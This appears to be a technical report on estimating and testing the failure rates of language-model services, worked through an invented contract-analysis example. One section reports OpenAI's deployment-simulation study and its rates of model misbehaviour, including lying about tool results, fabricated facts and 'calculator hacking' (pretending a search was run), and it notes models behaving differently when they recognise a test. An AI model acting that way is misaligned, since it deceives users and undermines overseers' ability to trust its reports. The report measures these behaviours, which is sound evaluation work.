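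A single failure budget can hide a serious problem with one group of inputs. An overall limit of 0.2% allows the contract service 1,800 failures in a 90-day quarter, and at its current rates it would have about 1,323. If an update raised the failure rate on very long contracts from 3% to 8%, the expected total would rise to 1,773. That is still within the budget, so releases would continue while the service misread about one in twelve very long contracts. A separate budget of 1% for those contracts would allow only 90 failures a quarter, and even at the current rate of 3%, the service would reach that limit in 30 days.

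Severe failures need a separate limit. Google contrasts a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down for the second fault.

Error budgets are also difficult to apply to language models in practice. Monitoring software can easily count requests that time out or return an error code, but an answer based on a misread contract looks like any other. A grader therefore has to check a sample of the answers before the budget is useful.

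### What each measure hides

Pan and colleagues call mean task success the least informative form of evidence. The alternatives have blind spots of their own:

| Measure | Value for the contract service | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.147% | Which contracts fail |
| Rate per length band | 0.1%, 0.3% and 3% | A template or language that fails far more often than the rest of its band |
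| 99th percentile of failure probability | 0.3% | How bad the worst 1% is |
| Mean failure probability of the worst 1% | 3% | Differences within that 1%, and problems outside it |
| Success on all of four repeats | 99.4% | Whether the same contracts fail every time, and how severe the failures are |
| Severity-weighted loss | $15,990 a day | Whether the loss comes from many small errors or a few huge ones |

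These values are based on the assumptions that all contracts in a length band have the same failure probability and that repeated attempts are independent. The dollar figure is based on the invented costs below.

The 99th percentile is the failure probability that 99% of requests do not exceed. Here it is 0.3%, because short and medium contracts make up exactly 99% of the traffic. It would still be 0.3% if the service misread every very long contract.

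The mean of the worst cases, known in finance as conditional value at risk, does reflect the values beyond that cut-off. It is the average failure probability over a chosen share of requests, those most likely to fail, and it depends on the size of that share. Worst-tail degradation, the measure from the pseudo-word experiment, is the same kind of average applied to losses of accuracy. The worst 5% of the service's requests consists of all the very long contracts and some medium ones, so its mean failure probability is (1 × 3% + 4 × 0.3%) / 5 = 0.84%.

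The mean for the worst 1% also depends on whether the failure probabilities belong to whole bands or to individual contracts. Suppose an average of 14.7 contracts a day are certain to fail and the others never do. The average failure rate and the rate in each band stay the same. But the 100 worst contracts now include all 14.7 that fail, so their mean failure probability is 14.7% instead of 3%.

Severity-weighted loss multiplies the probability of a failure by its average cost. Suppose a failure costs $50 on a short contract, $200 on a medium one and $5,000 on a very long one. The expected daily loss is then $450 + $540 + $15,000 = $15,990, and very long contracts account for 94% of it. This figure can mislead if severity is heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are benign but a few are catastrophic. Pan and colleagues say this is common with AI agents. An average loss of $13,700 a day could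 come from small claims every day or from one $5 million claim a year.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time could still have a good average. They report a separate safety score, equal to 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. But this score is also an average, so an agent with high-severity violations on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with low-severity violations on 4%. The frequency of severe violations is therefore worth reporting separately.

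### Consistency over repeated runs

Pass^k is the probability that a system succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. Systems A and B from the start of this report were both 99% accurate, but A failed at random while B always failed on the same 1% of inputs. A's pass^4 is 0.99^4, or 96.1%, and B's is 99%. B scores higher even though a user with one of the inputs it fails on never gets a correct answer.

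Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. They run each of T tasks several times and let p_t be the share of successful runs on task t. Then

Outcome consistency = (1/T) × ((2p_1 − 1)² + (2p_2 − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²)

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². A task scores 0 at p = 0.5, 0.64 at p = 0.9, and 1 at p = 0 or p = 1. Because a system that always fails also gets a perfect consistency score, the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

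The researchers ran each task five times, which is too few to reveal rare failures. A task with a 1% failure rate succeeds on all five runs about 95% of the time. Small samples also inflate the score. A task with a true success rate of 0.5 should score 0, but its expected score from five runs is 0.2.

They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of agent tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, which other researchers had checked for errors. Accuracy rose steadily on both. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways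 to solve a task.

The models generally recovered well from tool failures, but many were sensitive to rewording of the instructions. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates, but on GAIA it was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, so a service could not rely on it to decide which answers a person should check.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to manage than random ones, because developers can debug them or add safeguards. Developers can do this only after someone has identified those tasks.

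More recent models still do much worse when they have to be right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

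If c of the six answers are correct, the estimate of pass^4 is the share of all possible sets of four answers that contain no error:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The result is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

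The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% on the 16-answer measure (range 80.5% to 92.4%). If errors had been independent and spread evenly over all questions, that average would have been about 60%. It was higher because the errors were concentrated on a few questions.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, behaves much like System B. It scored 97.8% on a single try, 97.9% when at least one of four tries had to succeed, and 97.5% when all four had to succeed. Retrying would fix almost none of its errors. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer measure came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

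Small changes to a question also affected whether models failed. When one of the top 12 models made any error in a family of four questions, it made errors on only one of them in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. A test with only one example of each kind of contract could easily miss such a failure. Different models also tended to fail on the same question within a family. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three caused few errors.

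The 85.8% figure does not estimate how often a contract service would succeed. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had already caused at least one model to fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving images. The questions were also single requests, with no long context.

Their results do show how much definitions and grading matter. They counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its score on the 16-answer measure from 67.4% to 63.0%. They also had a second model check answers the grader had marked wrong, and it flagged 3% of these as possibly correct, or about 0.3% of all answers. An error of that size hardly matters when models fail on several percent of questions. But it is twice the contract service's failure rate, so the service would need a more accurate grader to test its target.

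## Building tests that match real use

A system's failure rate depends so heavily on the operational profile that the figure is meaningless without one. *Driving Automated Open-Architecture Testing* (Luqi, Berzins and Dailey, 2009) shows this with two inputs. Suppose a program handles input x correctly and fails on input y. If y makes up a share w of the requests and x makes up the rest, the failure rate is w, so the same program can have any failure rate from 0 to 1.

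The contract service's average failure rate of 0.147% holds only for its present mix of 90% short, 9% medium and 1% very long contracts. For a client whose mix is 50%, 30% and 20%, the rate would be 0.74%, five times as high. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a similar case from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), where GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If four-fifths of a user's requests resembled the easier test and the rest resembled the harder one, the user would see about 84% accuracy. With the opposite mix, accuracy would be about 62%.

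Most tests of language models are designed to find faults rather than to match real use. Zhao compares them to driving practice in which an instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds hard. This exposes weaknesses well, but the share of botched manoeuvres is a poor guide to how the learner will drive to work. The number of faults is a poor guide too, because some surface far more often than others. Removing 100 of the faults in the IBM data that each surface once every 5,000 years prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

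### Musa's procedure

John Musa, who managed software projects at Bell Labs, developed the standard way to build a profile. He describes it briefly in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, using a disguised AT&T call-forwarding product as the example.

The team begins by listing the product's operations, which are complete tasks such as "process fax call" or "enter a phone number". For a large product, it can build this list in stages, working through customer types, user types, system modes and then functions. Next, it finds out how often each operation occurs. The business side usually has this information because it had to estimate usage to get the product approved, though developers often think nobody has it. The team can also use records from an earlier release or a similar system, or make informed guesses as a last resort. Dividing each operation's rate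 by the total gives its probability.

The team then divides the test cases among operations in proportion to their use. The call-forwarding product had 500 test cases, and 85 of them covered fax calls, which made up 17% of use. Within an operation, testers group the inputs that the program should process in the same way, such as all forwarding numbers in the local calling area. They choose a group at random, with each group equally likely, and then pick a specific value from it. The profile also determines how often each operation is run during testing, with some adjustment for critical operations that are rarely used.

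One practical reason to test operations in proportion to their use is that if a deadline cuts testing short, the most-used operations will already have had the most testing (Musa, 1993, *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*).

The equal-probability step is a problem for language models because it assumes that differences within an operation matter little, or at least that testers needn't know how common each group is. "Answer a question about a contract" is a single operation, but it covers two-page leases and 900-page agreements. Nearly all the variation that matters for long contexts is within operations, so the profile has to describe that variation too.

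### Sampling whole documents and conversations

The safest unit to sample is a complete request from the logs, with the full document, the question and any earlier turns. Padding short questions to the desired length would lose the connections between length and other features. Very long contracts probably have more amendments, defined terms and cross-references than short ones, and people may ask harder questions about them. Luqi and colleagues include a check for such dependencies between inputs in their procedure. They also compare conditions when the data was collected with present conditions and adjust the profile for any differences.

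According to Zhao, logs may contain few examples from important groups of tasks, privacy rules limit what a developer can keep, and users report only some of the failures they notice. A new product has no logs. One substitute is a usage model, which the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes as a list of the states a user can be in, with the probability of each move from one state to another. For a contract assistant, the states might be uploading a file, asking a question, asking a follow-up and uploading an amendment. A usage model can generate realistic sequences of steps, but someone still has to supply the documents and the wording of the questions.

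The next step is to divide the requests into bands. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, recommend dividing by features that predict difficulty, so that requests within a band are about equally hard. If the contract service also began to take follow-up questions, it could use four features:

| Feature | Possible bands | How to sort a logged request |
|---|---|---|
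| Length | Short, medium, very long | Count the tokens |
| Type | Lease, supply, employment, other | Use the file's label or a classifier |
| Position of the evidence | Beginning, middle, end, spread out | Have a person find the deciding clause |
| Earlier turns | None, one to five, more than five | Count the turns |

Position is harder to use than the other three because nobody knows where the deciding clause is until someone has found it. Tunctürk and colleagues had the same difficulty in a study where models listed the official hazard statements from chemical-safety pages. They grouped the substances by number of hazard statements, which the models were supposed to find out. To sort a real usage log, they would need something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. The contract service could have lawyers label a few hundred logged requests and estimate the shares from those.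 Position now has only a small average effect in large models, so it may be more useful to label the number of conflicting clauses.

Four features with these bands make 144 combinations, 48 of them for very long contracts. The service receives about 100 very long contracts a day, or roughly two per combination. It would have to merge most of the combinations or use a statistical model that uses evidence from fuller bands to help estimate sparse ones, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach* does. But if very long contracts are much harder, evidence from short ones will make them look safer than they are.

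Luqi and colleagues suggest varying the width of the bands so that each holds the same number of logged inputs, which makes the estimates for all bands equally precise. With ten such bands, nine would contain only short contracts, and the tenth would mix all the medium and very long ones. For rare failures, it is better to draw the boundaries where difficulty changes and accept that some bands hold little data.

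The share of contracts in each length band is also an estimate. If 10 of 1,000 logged contracts are very long, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the model fails on 3% of very long contracts, they would add between 0.015 and 0.055 percentage points to the average failure rate. A larger log narrows this range with little extra work, since counting tokens requires no grading.

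Testers also have to count documents rather than runs. Tunctürk and colleagues tested three models on nine substances, ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of its 69 runs on substances with several hazard statements, an apparent failure rate of 10%, but all seven failures came from the same substance. The researchers say the 267 usable calls across the three models amount to somewhere between 9 and 267 independent tests. Similarly, a developer learns much less from 20 questions about one agreement than from one question about each of 20 agreements.

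### Testing the rare bands more heavily

If the contract service sampled 3,000 requests in proportion to use, only 30 would be very long contracts. At a failure rate of 3%, there is a 40% chance that none of the 30 would fail. The remedy is to test the rare band more than its share and then weight the results by the real shares:

p = w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + … + w_K × p_K

Here w_k is the share of real requests in band k, and p_k is the failure rate measured in that band. Suppose the service tests 1,000 contracts in each length band and finds 1, 3 and 30 failures. The raw rate is 34 in 3,000, or 1.13%, which is not the rate any real customer sees. Weighting the three rates by the real shares gives 0.147%, as before.

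Equal numbers have a price, which the standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error) show:

| | In proportion to use | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on short, medium and very long contracts | 2,700, 270 and 30 | 1,000 each |
| Standard error for very long contracts | 3.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Standard error for the overall rate | 0.070 points | 0.091 points |

The estimate for very long contracts becomes about six times as precise, while the overall estimate gets somewhat worse because short contracts dominate it and now get fewer tests. The most precise overall estimate would come from about 2,430, 420 and 150 tests. The right split depends on which estimate is needed. The contract service has a separate limit for each length band, so it needs closer to equal numbers of tests across the bands.

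The same idea works inside a band. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) describes a sampling method for image classifiers and similar systems that uses side information about likely errors to expose as many as possible, yet keeps the estimated failure rate unbiased. The contract service might sample more contracts with several amendments. It must record how much more likely each contract was to be chosen, or nobody can recover the true failure rate.

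### Tests that need no answer key

Writing a correct answer for every sampled contract takes a lawyer's time. Invariance tests avoid this by changing the input in a way that should not affect the answer, then checking whether the answer stays the same. A tester can add irrelevant pages, move the key passage, reorder the attachments or reword the question.

Zhao explains how this variation fits into an operational profile. A profile usually records how often people want a certain thing, which he calls a demand, and leaves out the many ways of asking for it. Let P(d) be the share of requests that express demand d, and K(x | d) the share of those that take the exact form x. The failure probability per request is then

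p = the sum over all d of P(d) × [the sum over all x of K(x | d) × f(x)]

A test set with only one version of each question replaces the inner sum with a single value of f(x), which can cause a large error. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing only the prompt format shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points.

Here is how such a test might go on the contract service. The document is a 180-page supply agreement, and the question is how much notice the customer must give to end it. The tester makes four altered versions and runs each version ten times:

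| Version | Answered "90 days" | Answered "30 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 |
| 40 pages of an unrelated equipment manual added | 10 | 0 |
| Termination clause moved from section 31 to section 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Attachments reordered | 4 | 6 |
| Question reworded | 10 | 0 |

The one stray answer after moving the clause could easily be luck, but the six after reordering the attachments probably aren't, because a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time if the order made no difference. The notice period can't be both 90 and 30 days, so the service is giving wrong answers to at least one version, and the tester learned this without reading the agreement.

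A lawyer now has to check only this contract. Suppose she finds that an amendment among the attachments cut the notice period to 30 days, and that the service accounts for the amendment more often when it comes last. Then all ten answers to the original were wrong. Adding pages and rewording the question would not have exposed the error, because invariance tests detect only answers that change, and the service gave the same wrong answer each time.

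Disagreements between the answers to the original and altered versions do provide a lower limit on the failure rate. If only one answer is correct, the two answers can differ only when at least one is wrong. The probability of disagreement, D, is therefore at most the sum of the two versions' failure probabilities, so their average failure probability is at least D/2. If the service gave different answers to the original and altered versions of 4% of very long contracts, its average failure rate across the two versions would be at least 2%. That is over its 1% limit, provided the altered versions are as typical of real use as the originals.

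The change must not affect the correct answer. An added equipment manual may contain its own termination clause. A clause that refers to "the section above" changes meaning when it moves, and the order of undated amendments may decide which one applies. Zhao warns that a high similarity score between two texts doesn't prove that they contain the same request. Someone also has to decide whether two long answers agree, though this is usually easier than deciding whether either is correct.

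The added material should come from real files where possible, since artificial filler exposes only some of the failures that real text causes.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has tried the most direct way of matching real use, which is to replay real conversations with a model it has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

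1. Sample user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

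The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content or conversations, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

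The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). When smaller changes were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

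Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. Because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, a method can have a correlation this high by putting common and rare behaviours in roughly the right order, and still be wrong about one of them by a factor of five. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

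Some of the results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were. The figures are incidents per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

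Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that each rate would stay where it was for GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed, so assuming no change was hard to beat. The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had looked better in an earlier version of the analysis, partly because that version used 74 instead of 267.7 as GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts. The researchers found and corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

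The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast a sharp fall in the rate, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The simulation could still reveal that the behaviour existed. The search for unlisted misbehaviour would have caught it when it first appeared in GPT-5.1, according to a test the researchers ran afterwards.

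To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the replays and the software that serves users, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search or a file edit may not give the same result twice. In a separate study of about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, they had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool calls, a model asked to pick out the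 real session did no better than chance.

Replays also reduce the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests.

The main limitation for long documents is that the ChatGPT forecasts exclude conversations with file attachments, as well as traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise customers and developers using OpenAI's API. A lawyer who uploads an agreement, a company that searches its own records and a product like the contract service would all fall outside the sample. Long chats and pasted documents could still be included, but the published accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for uploaded files. The 20 categories also don't cover honest misreadings. "Fabricated facts", for example, counts only cases where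 the model's own reasoning indicates that a statement isn't true.

The contract service could run its own replay if its customers agreed. Its task is easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because a stored contract doesn't change between the original request and the replay. It could replay all of the past month's very long contracts (about 3,000) and a small sample of the short ones, then weight the results as above. The replay would be less faithful for follow-up questions, because the earlier answers in each conversation would come from the old model. OpenAI's simulation has the same weakness, although simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve its forecasts in early trials.

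OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. For types of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, searching about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out only those more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming the search catches anything that appears at least ten times. The contract service's limit for severe failures is 1 in 365,000. If it failed at exactly that rate, a replay of 200,000 requests would have a 58% chance of containing no severe failures.

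## How many tests a reliability claim needs

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than one request in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 requests in a row without a failure. Stricter limits need proportionally more, so the contract service's limit of one severe failure in 365,000 requests would take about 1.1 million requests without a severe failure.

### The zero-failure rule

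The rule follows from the formula for n independent requests without a failure, (1 − p)^n. The tester chooses n so that a system whose failure rate is at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
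|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Even a perfect score can support only a modest claim. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to turn plain-language descriptions into SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems. All 604 test cases ended without a conformance error, but this shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%.

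A clean result also does little to distinguish a failure rate near the limit from a somewhat lower one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 is 0.77 times as likely to pass cleanly as a model that misbehaves half as often, so a clean result is only weak evidence for the safer model. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold toward the safer model.

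The zero-failure test is the shortest possible, but it rejects many good systems. With 2,995 tests and a limit of one failure in 1,000 requests, a system that fails once in 2,000 requests passes only 22% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 passes 74%.

### What one failure does

If one of the 2,995 tests fails, the tester can claim only that the failure rate is below about 0.16%, instead of 0.1%. Supporting the 0.1% claim then takes about 4,740 tests in total, with no second failure. Failures also raise the number of tests needed for looser limits. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents trained by trial and error, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two.

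The number of tests needed rises steeply as the true failure rate approaches the limit. The contract service fails on 0.147% of requests, and its overall limit is 0.2%. To have a 90% chance of showing that it meets this limit, it would need roughly 54,000 tests sampled in proportion to use. The 1% limit for each length band is easier to show for short and medium contracts. One failure in 1,000 short contracts lets the service claim a rate below 0.47%, and three in 1,000 medium contracts let it claim a rate below 0.77%. The service's true failure rate on very long contracts is 3%, so more testing won't show that it meets the limit there.

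Developers usually want to fix a fault once a test exposes it, which leaves them with a changed system to test. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem after a discussion about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, with 99% confidence. One proposal was to repeat the same test after each fix, as though the software were new.

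Littlewood and Wright showed that this can be too lenient, because an early failure is evidence of poor software. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, their method requires another 5,635 clean demands after the fix, more than the 4,602 in the original test. If the first failure comes on the last demand of that test, it requires only 2,033 more. The method still assumes that the fix has not introduced a worse fault.

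Repeating a test until the system passes is also misleading. A system that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-request test each time. Over 14 attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 51%, even if nobody improves it.

### Why testing cannot confirm one failure in a billion

Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to software on which lives depend, such as an aircraft's flight controls. They considered a requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing.

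The obvious shortcut is to run many copies at once. If testing stops at the first failure, the expected duration is the average time to failure divided by the number of copies:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Stopping at the first failure makes the test as short as possible but very unreliable. Butler and Finelli wanted at most a 5% chance of rejecting a good system and a 1% chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often. Meeting both limits requires waiting for three failures, which takes an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies. They add that fault-tolerant flight systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

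Their conclusion depends on how strict the requirement is. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly for its highest integrity level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Why reliability growth models do not help

A reliability growth model uses the failures that developers found and fixed in a program to estimate how reliable the program has become. It fits a trend to those failures and extends that trend past the last fix, so in principle it could replace the long final test.

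Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input was 98% after the first fix, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these probabilities:

ln(p) = 0.2358 − 1.415 × (number of faults removed)

On this line, each fix cuts the failure probability to about a quarter. A flight-control system that processes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so its failure probability per input has to be below 2.8 × 10^−15. The line reaches that level after 23 fixes. But developers can't fix the 23rd fault until it causes a failure, which the model predicts would take about 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs a second, the wait for that one fault is 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

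Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in a real command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. He also points out that the last fix may have introduced a new fault, and earlier data cannot show how serious it is.

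This objection is stronger for language models. Growth models assume that a fix removes one fault and leaves the rest of the program largely unchanged. But retraining changes the whole language model and can move the failures to different questions, as with gemma-4-12B. A downward trend in failures across several versions might still be useful for planning, but it can't replace a test of the version users will get.

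### What failure-free operation predicts

Users want to know whether the system will work next month, which they can infer only indirectly from a limit on its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a system that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of running that long again. Their argument is Bayesian, so it starts from a stated belief about the failure rate and updates that belief with the test results.

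The same reasoning works for requests. Suppose that before testing, every failure probability from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible, the starting point that Littlewood and Wright use when they have no other information. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m requests all succeed is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After n clean tests, the chance that the next n requests are also free of failures is very close to one half. The contract service handles 3.65 million requests a year. 300,000 clean tests would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below one in 100,000, but the chance of a whole year without a failure would be only 7.6%. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 33 million clean tests.

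A more optimistic starting belief would improve these odds, but it would need other supporting evidence, such as how the system was designed. Littlewood and Wright also warn against treating 99% confidence in a limit on the failure rate as near-certainty that the system is safe. The remaining 1% covers every failure rate above that limit, including very bad ones.

### Slow systems that testers can run quickly

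Butler and Finelli restricted their conclusion to real-time systems and acknowledged that slower ones can be easier to test. A system that receives fewer inputs can fail more often per input and still meet the same limit per hour. They calculated the expected time to the first failure for a system that just meets the one-in-a-billion requirement, if each test takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
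|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

The last row amounts to about 14 million tests. Butler and Finelli considered even this table optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

Both warnings apply to language models. If each long request takes a minute, running 14 million of them one after another would take 26 years. But requests can run in parallel on hardware the provider already uses for customers, so running 1,000 at a time would take about ten days.

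The contract service receives about seven requests a minute, so it is not a slow system by this standard. Showing that its chance of failure is below one in a billion per ten hours would take some 13,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. It needs far less testing than that mainly because its target is much looser. Many uses of language models need a failure rate of only one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 per request, especially where a person checks the output. Demonstrating those rates takes 30,000 or 300,000 clean tests.

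In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that others often credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, because what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. By then, faster computers had made very large tests feasible, and the main doubts were about whether the test equipment, and whatever judged the answers, could be trusted.

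### The cost for the contract service

The following estimate uses invented prices. A short contract has 10,000 tokens, a medium one 50,000 and a very long one 500,000, which makes the average request 18,500 tokens. Input costs $2 per million tokens, and the answers are short enough that their cost can be ignored. Each request takes one minute, with 1,000 running at a time. A lawyer charges $120 an hour and needs 15 minutes to check an average answer, or two hours for one about a very long contract.

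| Claim, with 95% confidence and no failures | Tests | Running time | Model cost | Lawyers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% on very long contracts | 299 | 1 minute | $299 | $72,000 |
| Below 0.2% overall | 1,497 | 2 minutes | $55 | $45,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 minutes | $1,100 | $900,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 5 hours | $11,000 | $9.0 million |
| Severe failures below 1 in 365,000 | 1.09 million | 18 hours | $40,000 | $33 million |

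Running the model is cheap and fast, even for the strictest claim. Having lawyers check the answers for an average contract costs about 800 times as much. For a limit of one failure in 100,000, they would need about 75,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work for one person. Other methods of estimating rare failure rates can reduce the number of tests, but the operator of a service this size will still want a program or a model to do most of the checking.

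*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. A language model replaced human reviewers for most of the labelling. Compared with human review alone, this cut the cost more than tenfold and the time about fifteenfold, at comparable quality.

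### Several questions about one contract

Asking 20 questions about each contract yields less evidence than the count suggests, because one overlooked amendment can spoil several answers.

Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys. With m questions per contract, it is

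Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

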